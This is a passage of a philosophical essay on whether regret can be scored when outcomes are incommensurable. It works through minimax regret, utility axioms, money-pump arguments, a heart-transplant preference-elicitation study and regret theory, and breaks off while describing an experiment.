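# Measuring regret across incommensurable outcomes, and what it means for machines that score decisions

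## What regret is, and what it takes to give it a number

Regret is the discomfort people feel when they think things could have gone better, often because they could have chosen differently. In decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose, the word also means the gap between the outcome of a choice and the best outcome any available choice would have brought. Statisticians began using this measure around 1950, economists later built theories of choice around it, and computer scientists now use it to evaluate learning algorithms. The gap is easy to calculate when the outcomes are sums of money. Someone who took 10 dollars when they could have had 30 has a regret of 20 dollars.

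Many choices are between outcomes that differ in kind. A patient may have to choose between a longer life and a more independent one, and it is unclear how to subtract the value of one from the value of the other. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether there is a gap in value between the two outcomes, whether that gap has a size, and whose judgement determines it.

### The feeling and the number

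Felt regret is the emotion a person has, or expects to have, about a choice. Rational regret is regret that would fit what the person lost, whether or not anyone feels it. A regret score is a number that measures how far a choice fell short of the best available alternative, given a scoring function, which is a rule for turning outcomes into numbers. These three can differ. Someone who sells a painting for a tenth of its value may feel no regret, although regret would fit and the score is large. Someone else may regret missing a train, although she lost nothing by missing it because, unknown to her, it never ran.

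Philosophers have written more about the ethics of regret than about what the emotion is. Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, defines it broadly, in two steps. A situation for regret arises when a person takes one state of affairs to be actual and another to be possible but not actual, and the actual one is worse with respect to something she values. She regrets the actual state when she feels the discomfort that this situation causes. A gardener who waits a day too long to pick her tomatoes and loses them to frost regrets the delay because she cares about the tomatoes and the delay was worse for them.

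This definition drops conditions that other writers impose. What a person regrets need not be in the past, a mistake, or even anyone's action. In the standard case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who is driving safely hits and injures a child. The driver made no error, yet Williams expects him to feel regret and thinks the regret is fitting. Daniel Jacobson disagrees because he thinks the function of regret is to make people change their policies, and the driver has no policy to change. Richardson answers that people often feel terrible and change nothing, and that regret may have no single defining function. That seems right, at least as a reply to Jacobson, since his argument works only if the function defines the emotion.

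Williams identified regret with a thought, "how much better if it had been otherwise". Richardson objects that a person can think this, and can truthfully say that she regrets something, while feeling nothing at all. This is the reason for insisting that regret involves a feeling. The feeling can still be accurate or inaccurate, and philosophers call an accurate emotion fitting. Regret fits when the person is right about both what happened and the alternative, and the difference between them affects something she values. Regret that fits is rational in this sense, whether or not it would be wise or decent of her to dwell on it.

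On this account, regret always compares outcomes "with respect to" something valued, so a person can regret an outcome that was worse in one respect without believing it was worse overall. Regret can be mild or fierce, but the definition gives no unit for measuring its strength.

### How the score works

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defined the quantity now called regret as the difference between the income a person could attain if he knew the true state of the world and the income he actually attains. He called it "loss". Others had proposed "regret", but Savage resisted because the word was "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person always finds out what he missed.

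To compute the score one needs a menu, meaning the set of options available in the choice; a list of states, meaning the facts outside the chooser's control; and a utility function $U$ that puts a number on the outcome of each option in each state. The regret score of option $a$ in state $s$, with menu $M$, is then

$$R(a,s)=\max_{b\in M}U(b,s)-U(a,s).$$

The first term is the highest utility available in that state, and the second is the utility the chooser got. The score is never negative, and it is zero when she picked the best option for the actual state.

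*Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) is mainly about decision-makers who do not always learn which state occurred, but it starts with a case with three acts and three states. The table gives each payoff in dollars, followed by its regret score. For simplicity, one dollar counts as one unit of utility.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
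| First | 10 (regret 0) | 10 (regret 20) | 2 (regret 5) | 20 |
| Second | 1 (regret 9) | 30 (regret 0) | 1 (regret 6) | 9 |
| Third | 4 (regret 6) | 18 (regret 12) | 7 (regret 0) | 12 |

The calculation compares the payoffs within each column. In state 1 the best payoff is 10, so the second act falls short by 9 and the third by 6. In state 2 the best is 30, and the first act falls short by 20. In state 3 the best is 7. Decision theorists call the table of these shortfalls the regret matrix.

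If the chooser has no idea how likely the states are, she can still follow the rule of minimax regret, which Bonanno credits to a 1951 article by Savage. She finds the largest regret each act could bring, then chooses the act for which this regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 20, 9 and 12, so she takes the second act.

Under a more familiar cautious rule, the chooser compares the worst payoff of each act instead. These are 2, 1 and 4, so she would choose the third act and rank the second last. Critics had called the minimax approach absurdly pessimistic, and Savage held that this was true of the version based on payoffs but not the one based on loss. Bonanno describes even minimax regret as extreme pessimism, though about regret rather than payoffs, since the chooser considers only the largest regret each act could bring.

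The score also covers less than the emotion does. Richardson imagines someone who opens a box and finds £1 when another box, which she could easily have opened, held £100. A regret score would include the missing £99. If she is hungry, she may also regret that the box held no food, but no regret score would include that, because none of her options included food.

### Whether there is regret, and how much

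Bonanno (2017), a textbook on decision making, separates two assumptions behind the rule. The first is that the chooser regrets an act when another would have led to a better outcome. The second is that she foresees this regret and picks the act that best protects her from it. She needs only a ranking of outcomes to apply the first assumption, but to apply the second she has to measure how much regret each act could bring. A small example in the book shows why a ranking is not enough for that.

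Suppose a person ranks four outcomes from best to worst and has to choose between two acts. The bold act brings the best outcome in state 1 and the worst in state 2. The safe act brings the second-best outcome in state 1 and the third-best in state 2. If the outcomes are numbered 4, 3, 2 and 0, the bold act falls short by at most 2 (in state 2, where it brings 0 and the safe act brings 2), and the safe act by at most 1 (in state 1, where it brings 3 and the bold act brings 4). Someone who follows minimax regret would take the safe act. If the best outcome is numbered 8 instead of 4, the ranking is the same and the bold act still falls short by at most 2, but the safe act can now fall short by 5, so the same person would take the bold act.

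Under both sets of numbers, the bold act has regret in state 2 and the safe act has regret in state 1. Only the sizes of the regrets differ, but that changes which act minimax regret chooses. Bonanno concludes that minimax regret is "meaningless" when the utilities represent only a ranking.

Numbers that express only a ranking form an ordinal scale, and anyone may stretch or squeeze them so long as the order stays the same. To give regret a size one needs at least an interval scale, on which ratios of differences have meaning while the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Temperature is the usual example. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit. If $U$ is a utility function on an interval scale, the only other functions that represent the same preferences have the form $V=cU+d$, with $c$ greater than zero. The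 regret score under $V$ is

$$\bigl(c\max_{b\in M} U(b,s)+d\bigr)-\bigl(cU(a,s)+d\bigr)=c\,R(a,s).$$

The constant $d$ cancels, and every score grows or shrinks by the same factor. In cents, the worst regrets in the table of three acts become 2,000, 900 and 1,200, and the second act is still the choice. Unlike utility, regret has a zero that is not arbitrary, because zero regret always means that nothing on the menu was better.

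When the outcomes are not money, the standard way to build such a scale, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask the person about gambles. Her best outcome has a utility of 1 and her worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which she would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that brings the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise.

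Bonanno applies the method to Dave, who is in pain and can have surgery, take a drug or rest. The gambles put the possible outcomes on one scale, even though the outcomes hardly look like amounts of one thing. Relief gets 1, rest that fails to remove the pain gets 3/4, failed surgery gets 1/8, and the intestinal bleeding that the drug might cause gets 0. The worst regrets are 1/4 for rest, 7/8 for surgery and 1 for the drug, so Dave rests.

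A scale built from gambles measures only what Dave would risk for what. Treating differences on that scale as the sizes of his regrets requires a further assumption, which Bonanno openly adopts as a postulate. In practice, Savage admitted, a person can seldom write down his utilities with much accuracy, but he knew of three circumstances in which this does little harm. A single commodity, such as money or hospital bed days, may be so nearly proportional to utility that it can stand in for it. Rough facts about the utilities, such as symmetry or that more is always better, may be enough to find a good decision. Or there may be only two possible outcomes, success and failure, which can take the values 1 and 0.

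### When neither option is better

Dave could answer every question, as the theory requires. Bonanno makes the standard assumption that the chooser's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes she finds one better or finds them equally good. Her preferences must also be transitive, so that if she ranks one outcome at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third. Choices between unlike goods cast doubt on the completeness assumption.

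The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known example. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. It is tempting to say that they must then be equally good, and Raz argued that this is wrong. Ruth Chang later named the reasoning the small improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets it out in a general form that fits the careers as follows:

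1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career, with a somewhat higher salary, say, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the original two careers are not equally good either.

The last step follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If the careers had been equally good, raising the salary of one would have made it better than the other, but by the third premise it did not. Two options are incommensurable when, as here, neither is better and they are not equally good.

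Some authors use "incommensurable" more loosely, for options that people can rank without being able to say how much better one is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone for whom oatmeal is clearly a better breakfast than cereal, but who cannot say how much better. If she ends up with cereal, she has something to regret, but it has no size. In Raz's example of the careers, it is not even clear that there is anything to regret.

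The argument is valid, so its critics dispute the premises. Some think that one career is better but that we know too little about the two to see which. If so, a regret score may exist without the chooser knowing it. John Broome and others suspect that the comparison is vague. Just as it can be neither true nor false that a man is bald, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better, and then it is also unsettled whether the lawyer fell short. Broome's own argument for this view depends on a principle about comparisons to which several philosophers have found counterexamples, but one can hold the view without the principle, because everyone already accepts that words are vague. Chang accepts the argument's premises and adds that such options may still be comparable through a fourth relation, parity, in which neither is better and they are not equal. The crux is the third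 premise, which describes how the comparison strikes people. We would expect much the same impression, that a salary rise settles nothing, if people were ignorant of which career is better or if the comparison were vague.

Values such as long life and independence can lack a common unit even when many of the options that involve them, such as careers or treatments, are easy to compare. Ten years of independent life are better than three years in constant need of help, and we can see this without an exchange rate between years and independence. When values are incommensurable, some pairs of options may be incommensurable too, but not every pair has to be.

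The formula for regret does not work for such a pair. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a scoring function that gives each career a number ranks them, whatever the person thinks. If she declines to supply the numbers, there is no maximum to subtract from. Her ranking alone does not give a usable score either. The lawyer passed up nothing better, so by the first of Bonanno's assumptions she has nothing to regret. But she did not get the best option, because there was none, so a score of zero would not mean what it means for someone who took the 30 dollars.

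### Three treatments

A doctor offers a patient three treatments for the same illness and can predict their results with certainty, so there is only one state to consider. The treatments differ in how many years of life they add and in how independently the patient will live, rated from 0 (she needs help with everything) to 10 (she needs no help). In this example, we assume that each step on the rating is equally large.

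| Treatment | Years of life gained | Independence (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 9 |

Each treatment is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other treatment is at least as good on both dimensions and better on one. None of Savage's three circumstances helps here. Neither column can stand in for the patient's overall utility, and there are more than two outcomes. More is better in each column, but knowing that isn't enough to rank the treatments.

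The table does not show that the treatments are incommensurable. The patient may care so much about seeing her grandchildren grow up that A is plainly best for her. If she cannot say whether B or C is better, we can offer her B with an extra month of life, which is the small improvement test. If she then prefers B, the two may have been equal, or nearly so. If she still cannot say, either B and C are incommensurable for her, as the options were for Raz's lawyer, or she has not yet made up her mind. An observer would find it hard to tell which.

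Suppose she chose treatment B. Treatment A would have given her four more years and three fewer points of independence. Treatment C would have given her four more points and three fewer years. If B was best for her, her regret score is zero by definition, even though A and C each offered something she wanted and will not get. If A or C was better, she fell short, and she would need a rate of exchange between years and points to say how far. If none of the three was best, it is hard to see what she could have fallen short of.

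## The view that every choice implies a common scale

Someone who thinks regret always has a score could answer that the patient has already supplied the missing exchange rate. By choosing B over A, she gave up four years of life for three points of independence, so three points must be worth at least four years to her. People make trades like this whenever they accept a treatment with side effects. They rarely state a rate, but on this view their choices imply one, and anyone who wants to score their regret only has to work it out.

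A single choice is weak evidence for a common scale. The patient had to take some treatment, and she may have picked B arbitrarily. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that someone who chooses arbitrarily between two options need not be indifferent between them. The better argument starts from the patient's preferences as a whole. If they meet four conditions, she has a utility function, which gives each of her regrets a size.

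### From one indifference to a ratio of regrets

The conditions are the axioms of a theorem von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The first two, completeness and transitivity, must hold for gambles as well as for outcomes that are certain. The third, independence, is that if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y when the two gambles are otherwise the same. The fourth, continuity, is that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Her preferences meet all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents her as always choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero and the unit of that function are arbitrary.

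Suppose the patient ranks treatment C first, B second and A last. We ask her about gambles, as with Dave, and find that she is indifferent between B and a gamble that brings C with probability 0.7 and A otherwise. Then

$$U(B)=0.7\,U(C)+0.3\,U(A),$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac{U(C)-U(B)}{U(C)-U(A)}=0.3.$$

The top of the fraction is her regret score for choosing B, and the bottom is her regret score for choosing A. So her regret for choosing B is three tenths of her regret for choosing A, whatever zero and unit we pick. We did not have to ask her how many years a point of independence is worth. Scoring three treatments required one answer from her, and each further treatment would require one more.

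This is a strong argument because the scale comes from the patient's own attitudes, however different the outcomes are. But a real patient might take the gamble at 0.9, choose treatment B at 0.5, and be unable to say which she prefers in between. If her preferences are complete, there is a probability in that range at which she would switch, and she has not found it. If they are incomplete, there may be no single such probability, and then her preferences don't determine the ratio.

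Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, thought it "very dubious" whether the idealisation of completeness was appropriate, and the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps "the most questionable" of the axioms. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) quote both remarks in *Consequences of comparability* but defend completeness.

### When the chooser cannot tell

The simplest defence is that the patient does have a preference in the middle range but does not know what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a 2022 paper by Forrester with the version of this reply that concerns value. The patient has never lived at an independence rating of 5. If she had, she might find it easy to compare B with C.

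Another argument for the view is that it leaves less to explain. Suppose a long row of legal careers, each paying slightly more than the one before, runs from one plainly worse than Raz's musical career to one plainly better. If all careers are comparable, the row changes from worse to better in one place, perhaps with an equally good career in between. If some are incommensurable with the musical career, there are two borders to explain, one at each end of the incommensurable stretch. Neither border looks sharp. A defender of incommensurability may attribute this to vagueness or ignorance, but either of those might then explain the whole stretch.

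This point has some force, but even one hidden border is hard to explain. It is hard to imagine what would make a legal career better than the musical one at a salary of 81,240 dollars but not at 81,230. Someone who believes in objective facts about value can say that the fact exists but nobody has found it. That answer is harder to defend for preferences, because the fact would have to be about the patient. If she knows all about both treatments, has thought about them for a month and still leans neither way, it is hard to say what her hidden preference would consist in.

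Dorr and colleagues reply that people often don't know their own preferences, for instance when they cannot tell which of two cuisines they would rather have for dinner. They suspect that the small improvement argument is appealing because people confuse not knowing their preference with not having one. This is a fair warning against inferring from a patient's hesitation that the patient has no preference. But it gives no reason to think that people always have a preference, and Dorr and colleagues turn to evidence from language to argue for that.

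### The grammar of "better"

If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it sounds valid to infer that Kyle's is better than Taylor's. But if the two papers were incommensurable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) observe that the inference sounds just as valid with other adjectives, including made-up ones. It doesn't sound valid for every relation, since nobody concludes that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor is not part of the computer. They argue that the best explanation is that comparative words obey a logical principle: if it makes sense to ask how good each of two things is, then one of them is at least as good as the other.

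A further argument against incommensurability starts from another inference that sounds valid: if one career is good and another is not, the first is better. The argument applies this to a row of clarinet careers, running from wretched to splendid, in which each pays ten dollars a year more than the last. Believers in incommensurability think that, for some neighbouring pair, there is a legal career incommensurable with both. They have no reason to treat the next pair differently, so they should think the same of every pair in the row. But in one of those pairs, the better-paid career is good and the other is not. The legal career supposedly incommensurable with both is itself either good or not. If it is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career. If it is not, the better-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, it is not incommensurable with both.

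Believers in incommensurability could make an exception for that one pair. They would then need another exception where careers become very good, and another where they become extremely good, until little incommensurability was left. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects this argument. The natural step to dispute is the inference that if one career is good and another is not, the first is better. A career could fall just short of good because it lacks something that good careers need, without being worse than every career that just qualifies.

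Dorr and colleagues move from values to preferences by noting that preferences can be expressed with comparatives. Someone who prefers tea to coffee likes tea more than coffee, and the usual Irish phrase for this literally means that tea is better with one than coffee. If any two things a comparative applies to must be either ranked or equal, then everyone who has any preferences about two things, even an irrational person, either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Dorr and colleagues suspect that almost everyone else would reject this conclusion. The same reasoning would also rule out preferring X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z, although many researchers think experiments have found people who do this.

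The evidence about usage is real, and opponents need to explain why the inferences sound so good. But I would not rest a regret score on it, because people may speak as if every comparison had an answer simply because most comparisons do. The argument's defenders think that apparent gaps are borderline cases, in which one treatment is better or the two are equal, but it is vague which. Even if the argument succeeds, knowing that a point of indifference must exist does not help a patient find hers.

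### Losing a month by trading

Another argument for completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can come to harm. Decision theorists call this kind of argument a money pump, because the victim makes a series of trades, each acceptable to her, and ends up poorer. Ruth Chang suggested the basic version for completeness. Suppose the patient has no preference between B and C but is not indifferent either, so an extra month of life with B does not settle the matter. Call B with the extra month B+. She knows in advance that she will get two offers.

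1. She starts with B+ and may swap it for C. She does not prefer B+ to C, so she may accept.
2. She now has C and may swap it for B. She does not prefer C to B, so she may accept again.

She ends up with B, although she could have kept B+, which she prefers. Whatever we think about trading years against independence, she has lost a month for nothing, and even a firm believer in incommensurability should agree that she has something to regret. If she had been indifferent between B and C, she would have preferred B+ to C and refused the first swap.

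Thornley replies that nothing forces her to lose the month. She can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up B+, she refuses B and keeps C. Refusing B goes against none of her preferences, since she does not prefer B to C. Thornley argues that the policy protects her from every money pump for completeness and never makes her act against a preference, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her later choices and take them into account in earlier ones.

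A person who always refuses to swap C for B has not necessarily closed the gap by coming to prefer C, because her refusal depends on what happened before. If she had earlier turned down C with an extra month, the same policy would have her refuse C and take B. No single ranking of B and C fits both cases, so no fixed scoring function for the treatments does either.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) presents a longer pump that is meant to be inescapable. It relies on a principle of precaution, which forbids passing up a sure thing when going on could bring something worse but nothing better. In a version for our patient, she starts with B and is offered, in order, B less one month, B less two months, C, and C less one month. Accepting any offer ends the trading, and if she refuses all four, she keeps B. We assume that losing a month or two does not settle the choice between B and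 C.

She reasons backwards. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she has no preference between B and C less one month. So at the third offer it is safer to take C, because refusing could leave her with C less one month and could not leave her with anything she prefers to C. At the second offer she is in effect choosing between B less two months and C, and again might accept or refuse. So at the first offer it is safer to take B less one month. She gives up a month, although she could have kept B by refusing every offer.

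Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. If she has refused C at the third offer, the policy forbids her to take C less one month at the fourth, so going past the third offer is no longer a risk. Likewise, once she has refused B less one month, she will not accept B less two months. Gustafsson's argument needs a principle that rules out such policies, and he uses what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there. If that is right, having turned down C gives her no reason to turn down anything now.

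So the argument depends on whether options a person has already refused may count in what she does next. Separability, which says they may not, is attractive because it guards against throwing good money after bad. But regret is a concern with options that are gone, so anyone who takes it seriously has some reason to hesitate over separability. I think the money pump shows that a person with gaps in her preferences needs a policy, but not that she must fill the gaps.

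As Gustafsson understands completeness, the patient only needs a way to rank any two outcomes when the question comes up. She need not have ranked every pair in advance, just as a calculator does not store the sum of every pair of numbers. But as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail if his argument for completeness fails.

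### A dollar in an unmarked box

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a case in which gaps cause trouble without any trading. Someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and adding a dollar to either would not give her one. A fair coin decides which goes into the left box and which into the right. She does not see how the coin lands, but she sees someone put a dollar into the right box. She may take one box. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening because the dollar sweetens a box whose contents she cannot see.

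Surely she should take the right box, since it offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the left one, plus a dollar. But she knows that she would not prefer the right box if she could see inside both. If the coin put the egg on the left, the right box holds the album and a dollar, which she does not prefer to the egg. If it put the album on the left, the right box holds the egg and a dollar, which she does not prefer to the album.

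This is a problem for measures of regret that compare outcomes state by state. If she takes the left box, she has not passed up anything she prefers in either state, so she seems to have nothing to regret, even though leaving the dollar looks foolish.

With complete preferences the problem cannot arise. Let $e$ and $w$ be her utilities for the egg and the wedding album, and let $e^+$ and $w^+$ be her utilities for each of them with a dollar. If the right box were no better in either state, we would have $w^+\le e$ and $e^+\le w$. Since a dollar is always an improvement, it would follow that

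$$w<w^+\le e<e^+\le w,$$

which is impossible. So there is at least one state in which taking the left box would leave her with a positive regret score. Her expected regret is also lower if she takes the right box. A defender of completeness can fairly count this as a success, because the score agrees with good sense.

She can prefer the right box without having complete preferences, by comparing the boxes as gambles. By the independence axiom, a gamble on the egg or the album gets better if we replace the album with the album and a dollar, and better again if we replace the egg with the egg and a dollar. If her strict preferences are transitive, she therefore prefers the right box, even if she cannot rank the egg against the album. Hare favoured taking the dollar. The case does count against the idea that a person with incomplete preferences can decide under uncertainty by checking, state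 by state, whether she would have passed up something better.

### Scoring heart transplants

These arguments don't prove completeness, but a common scale might still work well enough in practice, whether or not some outcomes are incommensurable. The best practical evidence I know of comes from medicine. US officials are reviewing the rules that decide who gets a donated heart, which have to balance different kinds of goals, such as years of life gained and fairness to disadvantaged patients. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) set out to learn how people trade these goals against one another, and then to find the allocation policy that does best on the resulting scale.

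Researchers had previously mostly asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues asked instead about results for the whole system, because they wanted people to judge which results were better and let the computer work out how to achieve them. Each question compared two sets of results on six measures: life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. In one question, option B had 0.7 more life years per donor and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for socio-economically disadvantaged patients. Participants could choose A, B, or "too close to call".

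The program assumed that each person's utility was a weighted sum of the six measures. Each answer ruled out some of the possible weights, and the program used the earlier answers to pick the next question. The 26 people who finished, all from academic communities, needed about 40 questions on average (range 17 to 74). They then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, as a test. Using each person's learned weights, the program predicted 75.8% of the test answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". When the researchers also forgave errors on pairs that the program scored within 0.1 of each other, the figure rose to 93.6%.

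Half of the participants had also explained their answers in writing. The researchers gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, which could in principle pick up on reasoning that no weighted sum captures. For these 13 people, the weighted sums got 82.3% of the test answers right, and the best language-model method, which also used the learned weights, got 79.2%.

Finally, the researchers averaged the weights and trained a policy to do well on them. They tested it in a simulation built on real records from April to December 2019, and compared it with the best allocation possible with perfect knowledge of the future. Current US policy achieved 0.66 of that allocation's utility, and the new policy achieved 0.95.

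We can turn these figures into regret scores by subtracting each policy's utility from the ideal allocation's 0.466. Current policy had a utility of 0.308, which gives a regret of 0.158, and the new policy had a utility of 0.441, which gives a regret of 0.025. These scores cover six unlike outcomes, with weights that came from people's own answers, so anyone who says that such scores are impossible has to explain what is wrong with these.

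Part of the explanation is that hard trade-offs barely affected the result. The new policy did better than current policy on five of the six measures and worse only on distance, which had a weight of 0.04, so almost any weights would have favoured it. The researchers also tried a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years from it. This rule ignores the other five measures but still reached 0.92, so more than nine tenths of the improvement over current policy required no judgement about how to weigh life years against fairness.

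The comparison with language models is also closer than it looks. Thirteen people answered ten test questions each, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130. The result is good evidence that the weighted sum is hard to beat with the methods the researchers tried, but weaker evidence that people's values have that form.

The researchers had a practical reason to assume that utility is a weighted sum. They prove that if we know only that two people want more of each good, any method that reliably finds the outcome with the highest combined utility requires, in the worst case, an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goods. They therefore needed some restriction, and they chose the most widely used one. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantee only that a utility function exists, not that it is a weighted sum.

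The patient with three treatments is an example. Suppose we score a treatment by its years plus $r$ times its independence rating, so that A gets $10+2r$, B gets $6+5r$ and C gets $3+9r$. Then B beats A only if $r$ is more than 4/3, and it beats C only if $r$ is less than 3/4. No value of $r$ meets both conditions, so a weighted sum can never make B the best treatment. The simple argument supposed that a patient who chose B because it was best for her was applying a constant rate of exchange, but she could not have been. Nor can a weighted sum represent the patient who ranked C first and was indifferent at 0.7. It would always put B less than three sevenths of the way up from A to C, but she put it at seven tenths. Her preferences break none of the axioms, but a program that fitted only weights would get the size of her regret wrong.

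The study could not have detected incommensurability either, because participants had no way to report it. The program treated "too close to call" as a sign that the two options had equal or nearly equal utility. Someone who found them incommensurable would have had to give that same answer or choose one of the options, and either way the program would have used her answer to narrow down her weights. Participants answered "too close to call" on only 12 of the test questions, which suggests they could usually choose. But the researchers had dropped everyone who gave up partway through, and people can choose between options they cannot rank. It would help to follow each "too close to call" with the small improvement test, using an improvement large enough for the participant to care about.

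The scores of 0.66 and 0.95 depend on all of this, because both measure how well a policy does on the utility function the researchers built from the answers. They trained the new policy to do well on that function, but nobody designed current policy to do so. The new policy would still score 0.95 even if the function misrepresented what people value.

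## The view that felt regret can itself be the common measure

The heart-transplant study derived a common scale from choices between outcomes. Another proposal is to derive one from the regret people feel after choosing. A patient who cannot say how many years a point of independence is worth may still know that she would mind losing her independence more than losing four years. Similarly, someone who has both a burn and a headache can usually say which is worse, though the two have little in common. Regret over lost years and regret over lost independence are the same kind of feeling, so one might be stronger than the other even if years and independence share no unit.

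Using felt regret as the common measure has an obvious appeal in medicine, where the patient has to live with the choice and may find questions about gambles artificial. To put a number on the feeling, economists try to infer it from choices, while medical researchers ask people to rate it.

### Regret theory

In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed regret theory, an account of how people choose when they are unsure what will happen. It assumes that people care both about what they get and about what they would have got had they chosen differently. If someone gets $x$ when she could have had $y$, the value to her is

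$$c(x)+R\bigl(c(x)-c(y)\bigr).$$

Here $c(x)$ is the value of $x$ taken alone, which Loomes and Sugden thought of as the utility she would get from $x$ if she received it without choosing it. The function $R$ adds to this value for rejoicing if $x$ is the better outcome and subtracts from it for regret if $x$ is the worse one. She picks the option with the highest adjusted value on average.

Suppose a doctor can treat an illness with tablets or surgery but does not know which of its two forms the patient has. The table gives the value of each result taken alone.

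| Treatment | Common form (90% likely) | Rare form (10% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 10 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Surgery | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |

Without regret, the patient would take the tablets. Now suppose she never rejoices, and her regret is a tenth of the square of the shortfall. A shortfall of 1 then subtracts 0.1 from the value of her outcome, but a shortfall of 7 subtracts 4.9. Tablets fall short by 7 if she has the rare form, so their average drops by 0.49, to 8.81. Surgery falls short by 1 if she has the common form, so its average drops by only 0.09, to 9.01, and she now chooses surgery.

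The choice changes because her regret grows faster than the shortfall. If it grew only in proportion, she would take the tablets however strong her regret was. To see this for any two options, let $d$ be the amount by which one outcome beats another. The total pull towards the better outcome is

$$Q(d)=d+R(d)-R(-d),$$

which combines the difference itself, the rejoicing on one side and the regret on the other. In the example, $Q(d)=d+0.1d^2$ for positive $d$. When $Q$ curves upwards like this, economists call the person regret-averse. When $Q$ is a straight line, she chooses exactly as expected utility theory requires.

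The theory attracts interest partly because of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Most people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of one million is more than 0.10 times the utility of five million, and the second implies that it is less.

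*Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023) shows that regret can account for both choices if one large gap between outcomes weighs more than the same gap split into two. But the paper also reports that more people choose in line with expected utility when experimenters lay out the gambles so that the shared 89% chance has its own column. The regret formula gives the same answer for both layouts, so those people were not following it.

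### What the theory takes for granted

None of this makes years and independence comparable, because the formula subtracts $c(y)$ from $c(x)$, so the two outcomes must already have values on an interval scale. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan point out that regret in this theory also depends on the unit of utility. If we divide all the values in the table by ten and keep the same formula for regret, tablets average about 0.925 and surgery about 0.909, and the patient takes the tablets again. To keep her original choice, we have to rescale $R$ as well.

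The theory adds even less for the patient choosing among three treatments with certain results. If B has a higher value than C when each is considered alone, then choosing B over C brings rejoicing and choosing C over B brings regret, so B still ranks higher. Regret can widen a gap between two certain outcomes, but it cannot create or reverse one.

Loomes and Sugden's more general version from 1987 looks more promising. As *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2010) describes it, this version gives each pair of outcomes a number for the net advantage of having one rather than the other, and the outcomes need no values of their own. A patient could then have a number for getting B when she might have had C, without a number for what B or C is worth.

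But the number for any pair is positive, negative or zero, so she still either prefers one outcome or finds the two equal. Improving one outcome always raises its number. If Raz's two careers started equal, a small rise in salary would therefore make the legal career better, which believers in incommensurability deny. Like expected utility theory, the general version assumes completeness, but it gives up transitivity.

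Bleichrodt and colleagues use three gambles to show what can happen without transitivity. The gambles depend on the same three equally likely states, and their payoffs are given as utilities.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All three gambles have the same average. The first falls short of the second by 1 in two of the states, and the second falls short of the first by 2 in the remaining one. To a regret-averse person, one shortfall of 2 is worse than two shortfalls of 1, so she prefers the first gamble. For the same reason, she prefers the second to the third and the third to the first. Each comparison gives her a regret of a definite size, but none of the three gambles is best. Even a complete set of felt regrets may therefore fail to put the options on one scale.

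### Measuring regret through choices

Regret theory could still be a good way to measure how strongly people respond to regret over money, which is a clear common unit. Bleichrodt and colleagues developed a method that assumes no particular shape for the utility function or for $Q$, and tried it on 55 students in Barcelona. Each student used a computer to make a series of choices between two gambles. The researchers paid every student 15 euros and picked six to play one of their choices for real.

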